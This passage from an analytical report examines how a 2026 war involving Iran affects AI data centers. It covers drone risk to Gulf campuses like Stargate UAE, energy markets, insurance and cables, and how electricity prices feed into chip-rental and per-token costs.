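- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming equipment
- underground construction and blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling
- sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

The UAE is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Both are closer to the Strait of Hormuz than Abu Dhabi is. A mountain would protect the chips from drones, but a data center inside it would still depend on power lines and cooling equipment outside.

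G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the project's specifics were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI reported good progress. Both replies are consistent with the Reuters report, whose sources also expected the first phase to go ahead. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and construction time.

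Scattering the campus would also make it less suitable for training. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. Inference is easier to divide because each site can answer its own users' requests. Smaller sites would suit a country that wants to serve AI to its own ministries and neighbors better than one that wants to train the largest models.

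### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the supply of chips

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar together planned 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity before the war. The main Saudi builder is Humain, the state-backed company that also invested in xAI. It aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more after that. Nvidia agreed to supply up to 600,000 chips through its partnership with Humain, and Amazon committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh. Microsoft committed $15.2 billion in the UAE.

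Investors kept these plans in the spring, but some paused them. Soliman wrote in May that the American hyperscalers had mostly kept silent about their Gulf projects and that some had decided to wait. People in the industry expected work to pick up quickly once they could see how the war would end, which implies that work had slowed. The war had still not ended in early December.

Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority would go ahead. Qatar had lost more of its export income than its neighbors had, so this is better evidence of confidence than a similar statement from Abu Dhabi would be. But the partnership could still build slowly. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry forum in June said major companies "aren't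 going to walk away" from the Gulf.

Humain's backing looks less certain because AI is not among the priorities in the new strategy of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The fund may continue to finance Humain, but the company has to compete with those priorities for money.

The Gulf's plans also depend on the US government, which has to approve exports of advanced chips. As a condition of approval, it required G42 and Humain to phase out equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and give up their investments in Chinese technology platforms.

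In November 2025, Washington approved 70,000 chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia together, far fewer than their planned data centers need. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its cooling and network equipment, the approved chips need 140 megawatts, less than the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The project's full gigawatt would take about 500,000 chips, so the Gulf would have needed several more rounds of approvals even in peacetime. The war gives American officials another reason to hesitate, since Iranian drones could destroy scarce chips that an American data center could have used.

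### What a 95% interception rate means for one site

Soliman argues that the Gulf can protect its data centers, mainly citing the record of its air defenses. By 6 May, 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched (about 5%) and 150 of its 2,201 ballistic missiles (about 7%) had hit something. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present".

The percentages are less reassuring for a single large site such as Stargate UAE than for a whole country, because the site cannot move and Iran knows where it is. If each drone aimed at the site independently has the war's average chance of getting through, 4.9% (253 of 5,208), then the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − 0.049)ⁿ.

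| Drones aimed at the site | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 50 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 99% |

Iran would need 14 drones for an even chance of a hit, and it could easily spare them. If it launched nearly all of its drones before the ceasefire of 8 April, it averaged about 130 a day, so 14 would be roughly a tenth of a day's launches. It would need ten ballistic missiles, which carry much larger warheads, for the same chance of a hit. To keep the risk from a 50-drone attack below 10%, the defenders would have to stop about 99.8% of the drones.

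These odds are rough and could be wrong in either direction. The average covers every kind of target, and a campus with its own interceptors and jammers might do much better than a hotel or a port. Some of the drones that Soliman counts as hits may also have landed far from anything valuable. But a large group of drones can use up the interceptors at one site, so later drones would be more likely to get through. A drone can also do damage without a direct hit, as the Bahrain strike showed.

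A drone strike would not necessarily shut down a whole campus, which has many buildings. A hole in the roof of one hall might stop a few percent of the chips, while a fire in a main substation could stop most of them. In Amazon's first UAE zone, firefighters cut the power, which caused much of the disruption to service. Separate power supplies for each part of a site would limit such failures, and the UAE's planned backup systems would also help.

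Spreading out has a similar effect. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites and Iran sent 50 drones, two or three would probably get through. They could shut down at most three sites, or 1.5 gigawatts. But ten sites need ten sets of air defenses, or a national system that can protect all of them. Soliman points out that defending a whole country is typically harder than defending a few points. The UAE's redesign combines both approaches, so the country may have to pay for both.

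The Gulf's power plants are also vulnerable, and Soliman accepts that Iranian strikes on them would be a far more serious risk than strikes on data centers. Backup generators can run a data center for a few days if fuel keeps arriving, but no operator would plan to run a gigawatt of chips on diesel for months.

The interception record supports a weaker claim than Soliman's: air defenses can make attacks on data centers expensive for Iran and keep most of the Gulf's capacity running, but they cannot guarantee that a particular site stays open if Iran tries hard to hit it. From April to early December, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, but no successful strike on it was reported. The site may have survived as much because of Iran's choices as because of air defenses.

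### Insurance and undersea cables

Ordinary property policies typically exclude war, and Amazon's insurance did not cover the drone damage, Moneywise reports. In the CSIS analysis, Farsakh asks how a company's board can justify a ten-year investment within range of missiles and drones, and what war insurance on that scale would look like.

Shipping insurance gives a rough idea of what war cover for a data center might cost. In early March, war cover for a single passage through Hormuz cost shipowners about 0.8% to 2.4% of a ship's insured value. Insurers might charge quite differently for a data center, which stays in range all year but is easier to defend than a tanker.

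Even a modest insurance rate would be expensive. Suppose an insurer covers the $30 billion first phase of the UAE campus for 1% of its value a year, or $300 million. A gigawatt of data centers running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the insurance would add about 3.4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Electricity in the Gulf would have to be that much cheaper than elsewhere to offset the premium.

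A Gulf government can avoid the premium by bearing the risk itself. According to Soliman, the Gulf states already provide the capital for many of these projects, so American hyperscalers have less to lose. That makes hyperscalers easier to attract, but it only shifts the expected loss to the state's budget. It also doesn't protect customers, who lose their service and perhaps their data if a drone hits the data center.

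Undersea cables are a separate weak point, because a data center that survives an attack can still lose its connection to users. CSIS notes that the cables from the Gulf to Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. A cable repair ship would have to stay in one place for some time in waters that most shipowners have tried to avoid or cross quickly.

A cut cable would affect some kinds of AI work more than others. A training run can continue for weeks with little outside traffic, and Emirati ministries could still reach a data center in Abu Dhabi over land. Users in India or Kenya would notice at once, because their requests would have to take a longer route or share the remaining cables with more traffic. The Gulf's plan to sell inference to neighboring regions therefore depends on the cables more than the rest of its AI business does.

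### Does the Gulf still make sense as a location?

Soliman believes that the war has not changed the Gulf's three advantages, which are capital, energy and geography.

The strongest argument is about capital. Few investors will pay $30 billion to $50 billion for a single gigawatt, and Gulf governments can wait decades for a return. Soliman compares the Gulf states with Ukraine, which expanded its defense technology industry while Russia was bombing the country, and with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under threat of a Chinese invasion. Neither comparison fits well. The war created demand for Ukraine's drones, whereas a foreign bank has less reason to use a data center that Iran might hit. China has threatened Taiwan for decades but has not bombed its factories. Still, Gulf governments have kept investing in AI abroad during the war, and nothing suggests that the UAE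 plans to stop investing at home.

Soliman describes the Gulf's energy supply as the cheapest and most abundant in the world, but Epoch AI found energy more expensive in the UAE than in the United States. Both may be partly right, since gas can be cheap to produce while electricity for a data center is not, especially if the data center needs a lot of cooling. The difference matters less than it seems because electricity costs so little compared with the rent on a chip. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a data center that paid half the American price for power would save an amount equal to about 3% of the chip rent.

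The geographic argument is based on latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometers from the Gulf and 13,000 from Virginia, where many American data centers are located. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Soliman thinks a service feels instant with the shorter delay but not with the longer one.

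An extra delay of 0.15 seconds may be noticeable in a spoken conversation. But a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer, and few users would notice if it started 0.15 seconds later. The Gulf also has competitors besides Virginia. A data center in Mumbai would be even closer to Indian users than one in the Gulf, would not depend on cables through Hormuz, and would be farther from Iran's missiles.

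Farsakh thinks Gulf governments are now asking whether their close alignment with the United States protected them or made them targets. The UAE had gone furthest, by signing the Abraham Accords with Israel and working closely with Israeli intelligence, and Iran attacked it hardest. Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance and, he argues, suffered less. He expects the Gulf states to follow their example and seek more independence from Washington while continuing to do business with it.

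The events of the war only partly support this. Iran hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and two Kuwaiti refineries in March, and struck American bases in Kuwait in July. Qatar's caution did not prevent the attack on Ras Laffan, and the damage there has cost Qatar more than the loss of Amazon's data centers cost the UAE. The presence of American bases and distance from Iran may explain the choice of targets just as well as diplomacy does.

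The UAE government has also publicly rejected the course Farsakh recommends. Its ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said at a conference in early May that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. An ambassador to the US would be unlikely to say anything else, but the UAE has acted accordingly, responding to the attacks by planning stronger defenses for an American-backed project rather than looking for other partners.

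Farsakh and Soliman disagree less about investment than their conclusions suggest. Farsakh also thinks that a more independent Gulf is unlikely to redirect its technology investment, and he cites Brookfield's decision as a sign that long-term capital is staying. Soliman wants the Gulf to spread out its sites, harden them and treat their defense as urgent, much as the UAE was reportedly planning to do by September. They disagree mainly about what Washington will have to give in return for the partnership. Farsakh thinks that Gulf leaders will look for better terms elsewhere if they continue to feel endangered by it.

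Gulf governments can find few better terms for AI than those the United States offers. The export conditions on G42 and Humain force them to choose between American chips and close ties with Chinese suppliers. A Gulf government could therefore limit how American forces use its bases or data centers without giving up its AI plans, as long as Washington kept approving the chips. If Washington treated such limits as disloyalty and withheld approval, it could stop the Gulf's buildout more completely than Iran's drones have.

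## Do war-driven fuel prices reach a data center's power bill?

Through November, the war did not noticeably raise the price of the gas that powers American data centers. It did raise gas prices in Europe and north-east Asia, which made electricity there more expensive. Olson wrote, in The Star's version of the column, that hyperscalers' reliance on gas was a problem because the war was "driving up prices", but Epoch AI found two weeks later that American gas prices had been stable since before the war. American wholesale electricity did become more expensive in 2026, but mostly because of the weather.

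### Three gas markets

Oil costs roughly the same everywhere because any tanker can carry it. Gas can cross an ocean only if the seller has a plant to liquefy it and the buyer has one to turn it back into gas. These plants are so expensive that gas prices differ by region, as American Action Forum's *U.S. LNG Exports Unlikely to Mitigate Global Supply Shock* explains. The U.S. benchmark is Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. Europe's is the Dutch trading hub TTF, and north-east Asia's is the Japan-Korea Marker (JKM). The table gives prices in dollars per million British thermal units (MMBtu), a measure of heat. An efficient gas-fired power plant burns about 7 MMBtu per megawatt-hour of electricity.

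| Benchmark | Before the war | Change from late February to late April | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Hub (United States) | $3.53, 2025 average | −9% | $2.93, June–August average |
| TTF (Europe) | about $11, late February | +35% | about $28, 14 September |
| JKM (north-east Asia) | about $10, January–February | +51% | over $19, March–August average |

The changes to late April are EIA figures reported by Oil & Gas Watch. The prewar TTF price is calculated from EIA's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), which puts TTF at $14.80 in the week to 24 April. JKM was $0.90 cheaper than TTF in January and February, according to the IEA. The summer Henry Hub figure comes from Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026), and the JKM average comes from RiEnergia. The September TTF price is the €84 per megawatt-hour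 in Trading Economics' *EU Natural Gas* (2026), converted at $1.15 to the euro.

In March, European and Asian prices reached their highest monthly averages since January 2023, according to the IEA. They fell after the April ceasefire and climbed again over the summer. By 14 September, two weeks into the renewed fighting, the European price was 2.6 times its level a year earlier.

From March to July, Asian buyers paid about $2 more for LNG than Europeans did and drew cargoes away from Europe. By early December, Europe was paying its largest premium over Asia in four years, according to gCaptain's *US LNG Flowing to Europe as Premium Over Asia at Four-Year High* (2026). Europe had entered the heating season with record-low gas stocks, while Asian importers expected mild weather and mostly stayed out of the market.

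### From the gas price to the power price

The price of oil hardly affects American electricity prices, because US power plants burn very little oil. In the EIA's October outlook, gas generates 40% of US electricity in 2026, nuclear 18%, coal 16%, wind 11%, solar 8% and hydropower 6%. Oil and all other sources make up the remaining 1%.

Gas affects the price of power far out of proportion to its 40% share. In much of the United States and Europe, power plants compete in auctions. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough electricity for the hour. The last offer it accepts sets the price for every plant. Nuclear plants and wind and solar farms make low offers because they spend little or nothing on fuel, so the last plant accepted often burns gas.

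Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts for one hour. Nuclear, wind and solar supply 55 gigawatts, coal supplies 15, and gas supplies the remaining 30. If the highest bid from a gas plant is $35 per megawatt-hour, every plant receives $35. If a gas shortage raises that bid to $70, the price of all 100 gigawatts doubles, even though gas supplies less than a third of the power.

When a gas plant sets the power price, each $1 increase in the price of gas per MMBtu therefore adds about $7 to the price of a megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so a $1 increase would add $6.1 million to its annual power bill if gas set the price all year. Epoch AI notes that power prices should rise by no larger a percentage than gas prices, because a plant also has costs other than fuel.

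Olson was therefore right that data centers depend on the price of gas, but wrong to assume that a war in the Gulf would raise that price in the United States.

### Why American gas stayed cheap

The United States produces more gas than it uses and is the world's largest exporter of LNG. A trader who buys gas for $3 in Louisiana and sells it for $15 in Europe should make a large profit even after paying to liquefy and ship it. Enough of these trades would raise the American price and lower the European price, but every cargo has to go through an export terminal, and the terminals were almost full when the war began.

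American terminals exported almost 18 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day in March, close to the record set in December 2025. According to the EIA's April outlook, they had "only very limited flexibility" to export more, partly by putting off maintenance. Higher prices in Europe therefore raised profits for companies with space at a terminal but hardly raised demand for American gas.

Where the cargoes go also matters little to American buyers. Ships diverted more American LNG to Europe in November than in any earlier month of the war, but sending a tanker to Europe instead of Asia takes no extra gas out of the United States.

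Expensive oil may even have made American gas cheaper. In March the EIA expected the war to have no effect on domestic gas prices, partly because higher oil prices would encourage drilling in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where oil wells also produce gas (RTO Insider, *EIA Expects No Impact on Domestic Natural Gas Prices from Iran Conflict*, 2026). In 2025, each barrel of Permian oil came with nearly 4,200 cubic feet of gas, enough to generate about 0.6 megawatt-hours.

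This effect was probably small. The EIA expects American oil output to grow by about 0.2 million barrels a day in 2026. If all of that came from the Permian, it would bring about 0.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day. According to the EIA's September outlook, total American gas production is growing by 4.5 billion cubic feet a day, so most of the growth has other causes. These include new gas pipelines and Permian wells that now yield more gas for each barrel of oil.

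### New export terminals

The protection weakens as companies add export capacity. In April the EIA expected the Golden Pass and Corpus Christi terminals to start up about 2.4 billion cubic feet a day of new capacity by December, according to OK Energy Today's *LNG prices soar in Europe* (2026). The government has also raised the legal limits on exports, though a higher limit helps foreign buyers only if the terminal has the equipment to use it. It allowed another 0.5 billion cubic feet a day from the Plaquemines terminal in March and 0.1 billion from Elba Island in April. On 1 December it raised the limit for Corpus Christi by 15.45%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026).

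So far, American gas production has grown faster than exports. The EIA expects exports to rise by about 3 billion cubic feet a day in 2026 and 1 billion in 2027, while production rises by 4.5 billion and 4.6 billion. In August the agency cut its forecast of the third-quarter Henry Hub price by 50 cents, to $2.87, because production was strong and export terminals were taking less gas.

Forecasts for 2027 suggest that the war posed little threat to American gas buyers. In January, before the war, EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) forecast a 2027 price of just under $4.60, mainly because of growing LNG exports. By November the agency had cut its forecast to $2.88, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). That is a 37% drop, even though the war made exports unusually profitable. The EIA expected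 prices to average $2.87 over the winter, from November to March, after a warm start to November reduced heating demand and left more gas in storage.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the U.S. gas price to be close to $5 by 2035, in constant dollars. World Oil's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026) attributes the rise to LNG exports, aging gas fields and AI's demand for power. If the United States had enough export terminals to meet all foreign demand, its gas price would rise and fall with Europe's, and another closure of the Strait would raise power prices in Virginia and Texas too.

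### What raised American power prices

The EIA expects American wholesale electricity to average $52 per megawatt-hour in 2026, up 11%, or about $5, from 2025. It attributes most of the increase to extreme weather, including Winter Storm Fern in January and an unusually hot summer.

In January, before the war, the storm raised the average price of gas to $7.72, according to the EIA. The agency's October forecast of $3.48 for the whole year implies an average of only about $3.09 from February to December. That is 12% less than the 2025 average, which is enough to more than offset the January spike.

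Price forecasts also differ widely across the country. The EIA expects prices in 2026 to rise 41% in PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes the data center cluster in northern Virginia. It expects them to fall 23% at the Mid-Columbia hub in the Northwest and describes prices at most other hubs as relatively stable. If expensive gas were causing the increase in PJM, prices should also rise in other regions that rely on gas.

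Growing demand and weather also raise power prices in PJM. The region accounts for nearly 45% of the growth in American power generation in the EIA's September forecast, and gas plants supply the increase in 2026. As demand grows, the grid operator has to accept power from more expensive plants, which set the price. Gas stocks in the East were also 11% below average in spring, after a cold winter. The effects of demand and weather are hard to separate, because a heat wave raises prices most on a grid with few spare plants.

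Data centers do not always make electricity more expensive. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research which found that average retail power prices fell by 3.5% for every doubling of data center capacity from 2015 to 2024. A likely reason is that a utility can spread the fixed cost of its power lines and plants over more customers. This works only while the grid has spare capacity, because a utility's costs go up once it has to build new plants and lines for data centers.

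The cost of building power plants may already be the bigger problem. The investment bank Lazard found that US gas-fired power costs were at a 17-year high in 2026 and attributed this to demand from data centers, according to International Business Times' *US Natural Gas Power Costs Hit 17-Year High* (2026). Lazard's estimates cover both building and running a plant, and gas was cheap that summer, so the increase must come largely from construction costs. Hyperscalers that want new gas-fired power therefore face higher costs, as Olson feared, but for reasons that have little to do with Iran.

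### Power prices in Europe and Asia

The war affected power costs much more in places that import LNG. The next table shows what an efficient gas plant would spend on fuel at the prices given above and at TTF's second-quarter average of nearly $16, from Baird Maritime's *High prices choke off global demand for natural gas in 2026*.

| Place and period | Gas price per MMBtu | Fuel cost per megawatt-hour |
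|---|---|---|
| United States, June–August | $2.93 | $21 |
| Europe, late February | $11 | $77 |
| Europe, April–June | $16 | $112 |
| Europe, 14 September | $28 | $196 |
| North-east Asia, January–February | $10 | $70 |
| North-east Asia, March–August | $19 | $133 |

In the second quarter, fuel alone cost a European gas plant more than twice the $52 per megawatt-hour that American buyers pay on average for wholesale power. European plants must also buy permits for their carbon emissions. The war accounts for only part of the gap, because gas was already much more expensive in Europe than in the United States before it began.

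Europe's average power price rose less than the price in hours when gas plants set it. If gas plants set the price half the time, the $35 per megawatt-hour increase in fuel costs between late February and the second quarter would add about $17.50 per megawatt-hour to the average price. If those prices lasted a year, a 100-megawatt data center without a fixed-price contract would pay about $15 million extra. Strong renewable output also limited Europe's need for gas, according to slides the IEA (2026) presented in July.

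The effect varies between countries because some use much more gas than others. RiEnergia reports that Italian buyers have also paid about $0.60 per MMBtu more than the Dutch benchmark since March. That adds about $4 to the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, while mainland China gets only 3%. The gas shortage was therefore little threat to Chinese data centers. Elsewhere in Asia, some utilities burned more coal, which helped cut the continent's gas demand by about 1% in the first half of the year.

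Asia is also the one region where oil prices affect power bills. Many Asian utilities buy LNG under long-term contracts that tie its price to the price of crude oil several months earlier. These contracts can shield a utility from a sudden jump in JKM, but they pass on part of the oil shock later. Regulators can decide which customers pay. Taiwan keeps electricity cheap for households at the expense of industry, according to Epoch AI, so business customers would probably pay much of any increase.

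High prices could last well beyond the war. Europe's gas storage was only 28% full at the end of last winter, compared with a five-year average of 41%, according to Young (2026), in *International LNG Prices Rise Amid Strait of Hormuz Closure*. Europe needed more LNG to refill it in a year when world supply was barely growing. An analyst at Rystad Energy expects north-east Asian buyers to delay many purchases until early 2027, when they would compete with Europe for winter cargoes. In late November the head of Germany's competition authority, Andreas Mundt, told the country to prepare for "higher and more volatile prices" than before 2021, according to Hoisch (2026), in *Germany should not expect return to low, stable wholesale gas prices soon*.

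This supports Epoch AI's rating of the energy risk as low for American data centers and medium for those in Europe and Asia outside the Gulf. It also means expensive gas gives hyperscalers another reason to build in the United States, where the extra demand puts more pressure on grids like PJM.

### Fixed prices and hedges

The price a data center pays for power can differ a lot from the wholesale price. The owner may sign a contract, often with a wind or solar farm, that fixes the price for years. In one common type, the two sides agree on a price and settle the difference between it and the market price. If they agree on $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price rises to $70, the farm pays the data center $20 per megawatt-hour. If the market price falls to $40, the data center pays the farm $10.

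Most hedges cover only part of a data center's needs. Suppose an owner in PJM has fixed the price of 80% of its power at $50 per megawatt-hour, and the market price then rises 41%, from $50 to $70.50. The owner's average cost rises 8%, to $54.10, while a competitor with no fixed-price contract pays 41% more.

This protection ends when the contract does, and new data centers have to sign at the new price. An energy shock of a few months may therefore hardly affect a hedged owner, but one that lasts several years eventually affects everyone. That fits Olson's view that a longer war would be worse for infrastructure, though the effect would be greater in Frankfurt than in Virginia.

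Other arrangements offer less protection. Many American utilities pass changes in their fuel costs on to customers through a separate charge. A company that runs its own gas turbines beside a data center avoids some grid costs, but it is exposed to changes in the price of gas unless it has fixed that price too. In 2026 such a company would have benefited from cheap American gas. Power bills also include charges for power lines and for plants kept ready for peak demand, and these charges depend much less on fuel prices.

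### Diesel

Diesel is the one war-affected fuel that American data centers buy directly. Most large data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and test them regularly. Diesel's retail price averaged $6.29 a gallon in September, according to the EIA, and a generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. The fuel therefore costs about $440 per megawatt-hour, more than eight times the price of wholesale power.

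The total is small because the generators rarely run. If a 100-megawatt data center ran on diesel for 20 hours a year, it would use 140,000 gallons and spend about $880,000. Its grid power, at $52 per megawatt-hour, would cost about $46 million a year. Even if the war had doubled the price of diesel, that would add only about 1% to the data center's energy costs.

Excavators and trucks also burn diesel during construction. If building a 1-gigawatt campus took 10 million gallons, the fuel would cost $63 million at September's price. That is about 0.2% of the $30 billion that the first phase of the UAE's campus is expected to cost.

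A diesel shortage could harm data centers more than a high price. In September, East Coast stocks of diesel and similar fuels were 32% below their five-year average, and the EIA expected them to stay about 20% below average through the winter. During a long blackout, data centers in Virginia might have to compete with hospitals and water utilities for deliveries.

### Household bills and local opposition

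In March, AI developers pledged at the White House to protect household electricity rates. The dispute over whether households should help pay for the power plants and lines that data centers need began before the war. If developers pay for these themselves, their costs rise even when gas is cheap. The pledge supports Olson's claim that infrastructure is the riskier half of AI, but not the claim that the war is the reason.

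The pledge is also hard to keep in full. When a new data center raises demand, the grid operator may have to buy power from a more expensive plant, and every buyer in the region then pays the higher price. A developer can prevent this only by adding enough supply to meet its own demand during the hours when it uses the power.

The Information had expected wartime fuel prices to strengthen local opposition to data centers. On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused the connection of new data centers to the grid while the state audited proposed projects. This was the biggest setback for American projects described in the EIA's outlooks. The EIA then cut its forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14% to 6%.

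Fuel prices probably don't explain the pause, since natural gas was cheaper that summer than the year before. The war could still have made voters less patient with data centers by raising their other expenses. Gasoline averaged $4.35 a gallon in September. But the EIA expects homes heated with natural gas to spend less on it this winter than last, and homes heated with electricity to spend only slightly more. Heating oil costs over 30% more than last winter, but only about 3% of American homes use it.

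## What do higher power prices do to the cost of running AI models?

Electricity makes up about 7% of the cost of owning and running an American AI data center. Doubling the power price would therefore raise the cost of AI computing by roughly a tenth or less. Chip rental prices rose much more than that in 2026, but the increase began before the war, and strong demand and scarce hardware explain it better than energy costs do.

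### What the money pays for

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical 1-gigawatt data center, owned by an American hyperscaler and filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the upfront cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year.

| Part of the cost | $ billion a year | Share |
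|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | 5.1 | 60% |
| Networks, building and grid connection | 2.5 | 29% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes, land and water | 0.3 | 4% |

The electricity figure follows from Epoch AI's assumptions that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers run at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to power use. Electricity is about two-thirds of operating expenses in this estimate, more than the half that the Financial Times reported. But operating expenses are only about a tenth of the total.

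The cost of servers and buildings includes financing. Epoch AI counts 24 cents a year for every dollar spent on servers. If the servers last five years, 20 cents of that covers their replacement and 4 cents goes to lenders and shareholders. For this data center, those 4 cents add up to about $850 million a year, more than it spends on electricity. If the cost of capital rose by half a percentage point, about as much as US government bond yields rose in the war's first month, it would add about $70 million a year, the same as a 12% rise in the power price.

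*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on the economics of inference, gives a formula for the hourly cost of a single chip:

cost per hour = P ÷ (Y × 8,760 × u) + kW × PUE × E + P × m ÷ 8,760

P is the chip's purchase price, Y its life in years and u the share of the time it is in use. The middle term is the power cost, which is the chip's power draw in kilowatts times a factor for cooling and other overheads (PUE) times the electricity price E. The last term is maintenance, at a yearly rate m. In one example, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) puts depreciation at 64 cents an hour, power at 8 cents and maintenance at 6 cents. Power is 10% of the total, but its share would be lower if the example included buildings, staff and financing.

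In this example, idle chips raise an owner's costs much more than expensive power does. Doubling the electricity price adds 8 cents an hour, while using the chip only 70% of the time adds 27 cents to the depreciation on each useful hour.

### An hour on one chip

Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many data centers still use, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, according to Epoch AI's April essay on the war. It rents for about $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year if it is never idle, so power equals just under 6% of the rent. If the power price rises by 70%, as gas prices in Europe and Asia had by early April, the owner's extra cost equals 4% of the rent. If the power price doubles, the extra cost equals almost 6%.

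Newer chips draw more power but also cost more to rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the servers' power draw at 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,944 watts per GB300, one of Nvidia's current chips. Networking and other equipment add 14%, and cooling adds another 14%. At full power, an H100 therefore uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour, and a GB300 about 21 cents.

The next table compares these amounts with several prices from 2026. The one-year contract price comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the market for AI chips. Amazon's price, from *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), is one-eighth of what the company charges for a server with eight H100s. The median for the newest chips is from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, and the owners' costs are from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*.

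| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Power per hour | Increase if power costs 70% more | Increase if power costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Epoch AI's example | $2.00 | $0.11 | 4% | 6% |
| H100, one-year contract, March | $2.35 | $0.14 | 4% | 6% |
| H100, Amazon without a long contract, July | $6.88 | $0.14 | 1% | 2% |
| Newest chips, median posted price, November | $5.45 | $0.21 | 3% | 4% |
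| H100, cost to a hyperscaler that owns it, July | $1.17 | $0.14 | 8% | 12% |
| GB300, cost to a hyperscaler that owns it, July | $2.31 | $0.21 | 6% | 9% |

The row for the newest chips is approximate because it uses the GB300's power draw for a group of similar and smaller chips. Power is a larger share of the owner's cost than of the rent because the rent also includes the owner's profit.

Expensive power also favors newer chips. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100 but uses only 1.4 times as much power, according to Epoch AI. If electricity stayed expensive for years, owners would have a reason to retire their oldest chips sooner.

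These examples use American power prices, which the war barely affected. With gas plants setting the power price half the time, a 100-megawatt data center in Europe would pay about $15 million a year more for power at second-quarter gas prices. That is less than 2% of the roughly $850 million a year such a data center costs, based on Epoch AI's American figures.

At the 14 September price, the extra cost would be about $52 million, or 6%. The increase would reach 12% if gas plants always set the price. Epoch AI thought an increase of 10% to 20% could stop some projects, but costs would rise that much only if an owner expected prices like September's to last for years.

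Developers also have reason to accept expensive power if the alternative is opening late. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a doubling of the electricity price would cut the roughly $10 billion lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data center by $441 million, while opening a year late would cut it by $543 million. A Wall Street analyst told them that an owner with power available will find customers "whatever the power costs."

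Their estimate may understate how much power costs matter, because they assume a GB200 earns $10 an hour, nearly twice Sarı's median for the newest chips. They acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centers are less profitable.

### From chip-hours to tokens

Many of a lab's customers pay by the token, so the hourly cost of a chip has to be converted into a cost per million tokens. The result depends on how many tokens the chip can process in an hour.

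SemiAnalysis tested GB300 chips running DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, with requests of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. When each user received 95 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 5.2 cents. Each chip cost $2.31 an hour, so it processed about 44 million tokens an hour. Electricity made up about half a cent of that 5.2 cents, so doubling the power price would add about another half cent.

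Other models can use much more energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the model's size. A million output tokens would use 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 0.8 to 17 cents at Epoch AI's electricity price. The paper's middle estimate is equivalent to about 4 cents. In March, SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI. If the power price doubled and the lab passed on the whole increase, the $5 price would rise by 0.2% to 3%.

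Anthropic's accounts lead to a similar figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on computing and had $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If electricity makes up 6% of its computing bill, it indirectly paid about $340 million for electricity that quarter. If electricity prices doubled and its suppliers passed on the full increase, the increase would cost Anthropic about 3% of its revenue. This estimate includes electricity for both training and inference.

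Software affects the cost of a token much more than power prices do. SemiAnalysis found that the same B300 chip could produce about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second from DeepSeek R1, depending on which software improvements it used. Serving each user faster also raises the cost. On the GB300, going from 95 to 167 tokens a second per user raised the cost of a million tokens from 5.2 to 13.5 cents, because each chip could then serve fewer people at once.

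### Is inference the lighter load?

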